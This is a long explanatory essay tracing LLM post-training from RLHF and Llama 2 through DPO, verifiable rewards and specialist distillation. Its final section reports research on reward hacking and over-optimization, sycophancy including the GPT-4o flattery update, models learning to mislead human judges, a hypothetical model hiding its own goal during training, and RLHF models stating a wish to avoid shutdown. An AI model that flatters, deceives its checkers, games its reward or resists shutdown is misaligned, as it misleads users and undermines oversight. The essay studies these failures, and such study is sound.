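Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023. Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI* (2023) puts it at $10 billion and says it caused Google's alarm, but that alarm had begun a month earlier. The investment showed confidence in OpenAI, whose advantages included its base models as well as its training method. By late 2025 the positions had reversed, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

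In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened its assistant, Claude, to customers. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the amount of human feedback. Anthropic had published research on RLHF and on its constitutional method, but it had not described the training of the commercial Claude in similar detail. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that developers had heavily fine-tuned ChatGPT, Bard and Claude on human preferences in ways that were often not transparent or easy to reproduce.

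Teams without large budgets mostly imitated ChatGPT. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes the chatbot's release as the start of a race that produced several openly available models. Early ones included Alpaca and Vicuna. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes 2023 as a year of simple supervised fine-tuning and attempts to reproduce the basics of RLHF.

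### Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of base models with chat versions of up to 70 billion parameters. The accompanying paper was the first full public account since ChatGPT of how a large developer had trained a chatbot on human preferences. *Llama 2*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, noted that Meta had confirmed techniques its competitors were only rumored to use.

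Meta began with public instruction-tuning data. Touvron and colleagues found that much of it lacked the variety and quality needed for conversation, so they set aside millions of examples and paid for 27,540 better demonstrations. They then compared 180 of the labelers' answers with the supervised model's answers to the same prompts. The model's answers were often about as good, so Meta moved its spending from demonstrations to preference comparisons.

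For each of Meta's comparisons, a labeler wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Anthropic's public dataset had about 166,000. Interconnects estimated, in a corrected figure, that Meta's data cost more than $8 million.

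Each round of training used new comparisons of answers from the latest models to keep the reward model reliable. As the models improved, the labelers' task became harder, and they more often rated the two answers almost equal. The helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 81% of the time when they rated one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they rated the difference negligible. Its average accuracy was 63%.

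Touvron and colleagues tried to use the strength of each preference by adding a margin *m* to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

In one version, *m* was 1 when an answer was significantly better and 0 when it was negligibly better. To reach the same loss, the reward model then had to score significantly better answers one point further above the alternatives. This raised its average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%. A separate reward model for safety was more useful, because one model had trouble learning both when to help and when to refuse.

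### Five rounds of training

After supervised fine-tuning, Meta trained five successive versions of its models, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the reward model selected from answers generated by the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller models were trained on those selected answers, so they were imitating a better model.

The third version, which had trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. In the last round, Meta ran PPO on top of rejection sampling for 200 to 400 steps of 512 answers each. A step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its whole run lasted 18 to 37 hours.

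To track progress, Meta used its own reward models to compare each version's answers with ChatGPT's. The win rate passed 50% for both helpfulness and safety by the third RLHF version. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Interconnects observed that PPO had given only "a small nudge" at the end.

Human raters found Llama 2 and ChatGPT more evenly matched than Meta's reward model scores had suggested. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time. None of the prompts involved programming or reasoning, so this comparison covers only ordinary conversation.

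The steady improvement is good evidence that the whole process worked. It is weaker evidence of how much the training method contributed to each round's improvement, because each round also used more comparisons, new prompts and a better reward model. Meta didn't train a control model for several rounds on new demonstrations of equal cost.

### Why Meta's researchers changed their minds

Touvron and colleagues wrote that many of them preferred demonstrations at the start of the project, because a demonstration gives the model a target for every token. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. By the end, the team considered reinforcement learning highly effective, especially for the money and time it required.

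The researchers gave two main reasons why learning from human preferences could improve on supervised fine-tuning. Even skilled labelers write answers of uneven quality, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the bad ones along with the good. Labelers are more consistent when they compare answers, so the reward model soon learns to give the worst ones low scores. The lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions, which supported this explanation. The researchers also thought that a model could find ways of writing that even the best labelers wouldn't have produced, but that people could still recognize as better.

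"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" argued that RLHF was fundamentally responsible for the superior writing of language models, which is more than its experiment can show. The paper also counted rejection sampling as reinforcement learning. Strictly speaking, most of Llama 2's rounds were supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, selected by a reward model. OpenAI's FeedME was similar, but labelers selected the answers. Llama 2 is therefore better evidence for collecting comparisons than for PPO.

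Touvron and colleagues also examined how preference training affected the variety of a model's answers. They sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at different levels of randomness. As preference training went on, the model came to give the same answer each time to questions such as the capital of a country, even at high randomness, but its poems remained varied. The test was small, but it suggests that preference training can reduce variety mainly where only one answer is right.

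### The derivation of DPO

Unlike Meta, most universities and small companies could not afford to employ labelers, train reward models and run PPO. PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, and it normally runs four networks: the model being trained, the version it started from, the reward model and a network that estimates how much reward to expect.

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to remove the last two networks and the generation of new answers. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective:

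π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

In RLHF, the reward is known and training looks for the model π*. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward in terms of the model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z

The first term measures how much likelier the best model makes an answer than the starting model did. The second is impractical to compute, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another:

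r_w − r_l = β log [π*(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)]

The usual loss for a reward model, −log σ(r_w − r_l), depends only on this difference. Substituting the right-hand side, with the model in training π in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)])

The earlier example with three answers shows that the substitution works. With β = 1, answer C had a reward of 2 and its probability rose from 0.1 to 0.343, a factor of 3.43. Answer B had a reward of 1 and its probability rose from 0.3 to 0.379, a factor of 1.26. The logarithms of these factors are 1.23 and 0.23, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. Anyone who has the two models' probabilities for both answers can therefore calculate the difference in reward without a reward model.

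A developer can now train the language model directly on recorded comparisons. For each pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

β × (1 − P) × [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

where P is the chance that the model's implied rewards give to the labeler's choice. The first gradient is exactly a step of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and the second makes the rejected answer less likely. At the beginning π equals ρ, so P is one-half. As the model learns to rank a pair correctly, P approaches 1 and the pair has less and less effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

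### Whether DPO is imitation

DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on a fixed set of texts with an ordinary loss. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as achieving alignment in a "supervised learning-like fashion". To test how far the resemblance extended, Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only the preferred answers from the same comparisons.

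In GPT-4 evaluations, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Training a model to imitate the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the supervised model that all three methods started from. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which none of the methods had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

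DPO goes beyond imitation because it learns from rejected answers as well as preferred ones. Its loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops further. If the aim were only to copy the preferred answer, the loss would rise whenever that answer became less likely.

But DPO in its basic form gives up one advantage of RLHF, because it doesn't train the model on new answers the model generates. The later experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that this matters, since DPO worked better when it used newly ranked answers from the model itself. Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO only on models with at most 6 billion parameters, and for conversation they used a ready-made PPO model that did no better than a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. A developer with more experience of PPO might have gotten better results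 from it.

### Zephyr and Tülu

DPO quickly became popular outside the largest companies. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it for Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned a base model on conversations written by a stronger model, then ran DPO on answers ranked by GPT-4. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that the process took only a few hours of training and required no human labeling, whereas Meta had paid for over a million human judgments to train Llama 2. Zephyr still relied on human judgments indirectly, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences.

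One of the paper's examples shows how DPO could change a model's responses. When asked to roast the user, the supervised version joked about burnt chicken and a cat that had won an award for napping. After DPO, the model offered "constructive criticism" of the user's creativity and communication skills, which was more polite but not quite what the user had asked for.

It was unclear whether DPO would work on large models until the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, ran it on a model with 70 billion parameters for Tülu 2. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* charts the effect on both win rates and answer length, which is useful because the judges may favor long answers. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu, estimates that DPO gives 80% or more of the final performance and is far simpler and cheaper to run.

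Meta also came to favor DPO. It tried PPO for Llama 3, released in 2024, but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). A year earlier, Meta's researchers had credited reinforcement learning with much of Llama 2's success. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta still used a reward model for rejection sampling, typically keeping the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3 thus learned from preferences in two ways, by imitating selected answers and through DPO.

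### Verifiable rewards

Tülu 3, from November 2024, added a third stage of training after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For the DPO pairs, the developers compared the model's own answers with those of other models. The third stage, which *Tulu 3* (2024) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used no reward model. A program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, for example, and rewards the model if it is.

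Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training multiplies the update from each attempt by its reward minus the average, which is 0.75 for correct attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses an algorithm of this kind, called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and therefore doesn't need PPO's extra network for estimating expected reward.

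A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers can train against it for much longer. Lambert therefore names over-optimization as the main problem with RLHF, and generalization to other tasks as the main problem with verifiable rewards. Generalization matters because most people would want a chatbot that is also good at tasks a program can't check.

DeepSeek made verifiable rewards central in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. The rewards came from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, which showed that demonstrations are not always necessary once a base model can solve some problems. But its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

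*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company repaired these faults in the finished model, R1:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a further reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers, mixed with data for writing and other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, including rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

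The third stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek used a reward model of human preferences only in the fourth stage, after the model had learned to reason well. Preferences were a finishing step for R1, whereas InstructGPT had needed them to become useful at all.

The table shows how the main public recipes changed.

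| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 13,000 demonstrations | PPO | None |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations | Rejection sampling, then PPO | None |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Included the best of 10 to 30 answers | DPO | No separate stage |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About a million examples | DPO | Last stage |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Thousands, later about 800,000 | Last stage | Main stage |

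Reinforcement learning also came to use a much larger share of the computing in training. For InstructGPT, PPO used 1.6% as much computing as pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, announced in 2024, kept improving with more reinforcement learning, gaining a similar amount each time the computing was multiplied by the same factor. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 processors, and that it was still improving when the run ended. He leaves open whether so much training teaches new abilities or only brings out what the base model already had.

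### Merging specialists by imitation

By 2026, developers wanted one model that could prove theorems, write software, use other programs and hold a pleasant conversation. Training a model on rewards for all these skills at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and then combine them into one. The Chinese company Xiaomi proposed a form of this in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), using on-policy distillation, a method that spread to several other developers within months.

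The model that will combine the skills, called the student, writes an answer, and a specialist in that kind of task supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. If π_i is specialist *i* and w_i is its weight, the aim is to minimize

w₁ KL(π, π₁) + w₂ KL(π, π₂) + …

Suppose the student gave a probability of 0.5 to a token it wrote. If the specialist gives that token 0.05, the logarithm of the ratio is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training discourages the token. If the specialist gives it 0.9, the logarithm is +0.59 and training encourages it. The student gets a correction like this for every token, whereas a verifiable reward gives it one number for the whole answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the specialist's answers would also cover every token, but only in situations typical of the specialist, as Thinking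 Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out.

On-policy distillation is imitation, because the specialist's behavior is the target, but it is mathematically close to RLHF. Maximizing the penalized reward in RLHF minimizes KL(π, π*), where π* is an ideal model that nobody has. On-policy distillation minimizes the same divergence with an existing specialist in place of π*. Earlier versions used reinforcement learning software, replacing the score with the logarithm above.

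In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed-task reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. It compared the student's and specialist's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student had chosen, because this made training more stable. NVIDIA adopted the method in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists in a stage where matching their probabilities was "the entire training objective".

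In a test with 309 billion parameters in *MOPD* (2026), the student matched or exceeded the relevant specialist teacher on most benchmarks, although an imitator might be expected to do slightly worse. The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced a mathematics specialist that had the same origin as the student with a stronger model of different origin. Under one version of the loss, two of the student's scores fell by 6 and 14 points. Under another, training collapsed and the same two scores fell from 52 and 65 to below 1. Evidently, a good teacher has to provide useful feedback on the kind of text the student writes.

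*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 added a reward for the final result to the teacher's corrections so that no single teacher would limit the student. There is also some doubt whether the student has to practice on its own text. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on fixed data did as well as the on-policy form, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. As in WebGPT, a well-tuned simple baseline removed much of the more elaborate method's apparent advantage.

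Developers have thus returned to imitation at the end of training, while continuing to use it at the start. In 2021, FLAN and the first Instruct models learned to copy answers from datasets and labelers. The student models of 2026 copy specialist models that reinforcement learning has already improved, so their imitation depends on rewards.

### What human preferences are still used for

Preferences remain useful for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone, clarity and how well an answer suits the person who asked. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning. The first and most important uses verifiable rewards, the second trains the model on software engineering, and the third uses RLHF to improve instruction following and "overall interaction quality".

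In recipes that merge specialists, the final model can learn these qualities by imitating one teacher that learned them from preferences. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher" mainly with RLHF on data that included newly collected preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that a reward model compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and scored it on several criteria. NVIDIA also trained the teacher to abstain when appropriate, which addresses the old problem of models guessing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division between one expert for reasoning and computer tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

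InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a single score, but NVIDIA now often uses a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing an assessment. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compares every pair of answers to a prompt. The reward also includes a bonus for good answers that are short, to counter the growing length of the trained model's output. Part of the data still consists of people's choices between chatbots' answers.

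DeepSeek has gone further and stopped using the older kind of reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own outputs against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains this judging with reinforcement learning too. The company reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Even DPO no longer always involves human preferences. For images, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses it on pairs in which the correct answer is treated as the preferred one.

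These recipes come from developers that release their models for download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their current training, so the public record may not show how much human feedback they use. Lambert wrote in March 2026 that RLHF and human preferences "haven't gone away", but were changing more slowly than the rest of the field and attracting less attention.

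## Whether leaving imitation made models safer

RLHF began as safety research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano explains that he wanted a practical way to train AI systems to do what people approve of. Critics who share his worries about dangerous AI disagree with him about how much RLHF sped up AI progress and whether training a model on rewards makes it more dangerous than training it by imitation.

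### Christiano's reasons for developing RLHF

Since 2015, Christiano had believed that the simplest plausible way to control AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions and train it to favor the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of many actions, and because a model might behave well throughout training and then do something disastrous before anyone could correct it.

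He was already interested in possible remedies, such as having AI systems split a hard question into easier ones or argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it later. A working system trained this way would answer that objection, and it would include many of the parts the remedies needed, especially a reward learned from expensive judgments.

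Christiano also wanted the failures to appear early. Critics said RLHF would hide problems, because it trains away behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that only looks good. He replied that researchers could still train models without it, or have weak judges train a model and stronger judges check the result. He thought that without RLHF, developers would just patch visible faults in cruder ways.

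Christiano had expected one part of the plan, methods such as debate, to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later said he had been off by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most compelling argument that his work had achieved little, since safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He had hoped that language models would help people judge answers better. By 2026, models judged many of the answers used in training, but often in place of people.

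### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that John Schulman's team would have built something as good without his work. He also thought that keeping models hard to use would only hide their abilities for a while, and that investment would then rise later and more abruptly, when people discovered what the models could do.

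One critic pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early can't have helped safety much either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit, so whether early RLHF improved safety overall depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

Oliver Habryka, who had argued that RLHF was behind much of ChatGPT's success, estimated that the chatbot added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, making this an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that range and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly toward powerful AI. He also worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make regulation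 harder.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect, or four weeks or more, to RLHF, while Christiano put RLHF's share close to zero. All these figures are guesses, but they show that most of the disagreement about acceleration comes from the unresolved dispute over why ChatGPT succeeded.

### Why imitation might be safer

Christiano conceded to his critics that a model trained to imitate won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward.

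*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) extends this argument to human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they had such control. A model that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so better imitation should make this outcome less likely. By contrast, a more capable model trained on a flawed reward is more likely to find a high-scoring strategy that nobody intended.

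One objection is that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so there is no record of what people would do if they could, and some would surely take it. The argument is therefore more convincing if imitation also keeps a model's abilities near the human level, but that would limit its usefulness.

Imitation might also produce goals that nobody demonstrated. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a model that imitates them well probably has to learn to plan, and it could use that planning for other ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is "a bit lazy" and is nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure a plan succeeds. A model that planned like that would predict people badly, and training would correct it.

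A harder case is a model with its own goal that imitates people perfectly during training so that nobody changes it, and then acts on the goal after release. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a model needs one part that predicts what a person would do and another that decides whether to output the prediction. During training, the second part always approves the prediction and so contributes nothing, which means training should replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. It depends on how thoroughly training removes parts that contribute nothing, which is an empirical question.

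Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a formal guarantee for an imitator that can query its demonstrator about what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, there is a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause it. They also proved that the imitator soon needs to query the demonstrator much less often. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because the model never queries a demonstrator.

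These arguments also don't cover much of what developers call imitation. The student models of 2026, for example, can learn any bad strategy that their specialist teachers found through reinforcement learning. LIMA's responses to malicious prompts showed that even a model that copies only good human answers can do harm, though far less than extinction.

RLHF keeps a link to imitation through the KL penalty, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is not a reliable safeguard for an advanced system. A good predictor gives some probability to strange actions in unfamiliar situations, because it is uncertain what a person would do there, and an agent seeking reward can exploit this. For example, if InstructGPT's supervised model would give a certain answer once in a million tries, training the model to give it every time adds a penalty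 of only 0.02 × log(1,000,000), or 0.28 points of reward. The model would still gain overall if that answer scored half a point above the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but so far it takes too much computing to use in practice.

Despite these concerns, Christiano thought a model trained with RLHF was probably no less safe than an equally useful model trained without it, though he was uncertain and expected the difference to be small. The models should be compared at equal usefulness because a developer who gave up RLHF might compensate with a much larger base model, which could bring its own dangers.

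### How far a reward can be trusted

OpenAI's summarization work had shown that optimizing heavily against a reward model makes answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect more precisely. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a supervised model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

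It rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the supervised model, and that model's gold reward counts as zero, the results follow two formulas:

- Best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost at four times the best KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is lost at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt and used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

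Random error in the smaller reward models can't fully explain the decline. If their scores were the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed, each extra point of score would still raise the gold reward by half a point on average, so the gold reward would never fall. Optimization must also have led the model to kinds of answers that the reward model systematically overrated.

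Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. A larger language model did not over-optimize more, which is mildly reassuring, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, but they warned that this could depend on their settings. DPO also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

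Moderate optimization still gave better answers than supervised fine-tuning alone. But a developer may not know when quality has peaked, because the score available during training keeps rising afterward. The gold reward measures quality only as labelers see it, so these experiments can't detect faults that labelers would miss.

### Telling users what they want to hear

One such fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write 154 sets of test questions, including some for sycophancy, and used them on Anthropic's models at various sizes and stages of RLHF. In the sycophancy tests, users described themselves and then asked for an opinion. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, more than 90% of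 the largest models' answers were the ones the user would probably favor.

The sycophancy in this study, which critics often cite against RLHF, was about as strong in models that had only been pretrained. It grew with model size, and RLHF didn't remove it. Longer RLHF training did make models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. They did so in answers to test questions, and nobody observed a model resisting shutdown. Christiano didn't think these answers were reasonable evidence that RLHF makes models secretly pursue their own goals. Perez and colleagues didn't test a model trained on written demonstrations, so their study doesn't compare RLHF with the kind of imitation it replaced.

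*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF should increase sycophancy. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If answers that agree with a user's mistake score *g* points higher than answers that correct it, this multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(g/β).

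If labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, *g* is about 0.2. If the supervised model agrees 30% of the time, reinforcement learning with β = 0.2 raises that rate to 54%. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the rate would exceed 99.9%, though real training stops well short of the exact solution. Imitation would only reproduce the rate of agreement in the demonstrations.

The multiplier also works in the other direction, so Shapira and colleagues tested which answers real reward models favor. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* selection made answers to those questions more sycophantic and answers to the rest less so.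 Across all questions, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised version.

They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to favor answers that match their own mistakes. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 this way, as Anthropic did for its assistant, but InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged prompts from customers. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

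### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy caused a public failure in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

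OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the sycophancy. Scores on its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

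This is the clearest case of a preference reward doing harm in a widely used product, but preference rewards differ too much to be blamed as a group. OpenAI said that one reward had restrained the behavior that another encouraged. A user pressing a button after a pleasant conversation applies a different standard from a labeler with written instructions, and InstructGPT's training relied only on labelers. OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes.

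### Answers that convince without being right

A more serious worry is that RLHF teaches models to fool the people who check them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing supervised models with versions of the same models trained further with PPO. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 people from Upwork to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with bonuses for being right. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program.

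| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judges' ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

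Approval rose in every case, but the models' answers were rarely more correct. Judges did worse than chance when evaluating models trained with the task-specific reward. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously criticized this result. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The model could not learn to answer correctly and was not rewarded for doing so, so it could score well only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, PPO with the general reward raised accuracy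 from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten texts this way. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real judges don't have time to check long sources. But their paper had presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation, so readers had good reason to think the result was more general than it was.

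Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the original human study, in which people accepted more wrong answers. Together, the two papers suggest that RLHF rewards correctness when the reward model has access to the evidence and persuasiveness when it doesn't. Critics of RLHF expect the second situation to become common as models take on work that people can't check.

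### Comparing training stages of one model

The Allen Institute for AI releases versions of its models from each stage of training, so outsiders can compare a supervised version with its preference-trained successor. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which comes as an ordinary assistant, called Instruct, and a reasoning model, called Think. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on two safety benchmarks.

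| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO then made both versions less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. These results count against the guess, made in the dispute over ChatGPT, that preference training does more than imitation to prevent bad answers. Good demonstrations can evidently produce most of the improvement, at least in refusing harmful requests. But each stage used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A preference stage designed for safety, like that of DeepMind's Sparrow, might also have done better.

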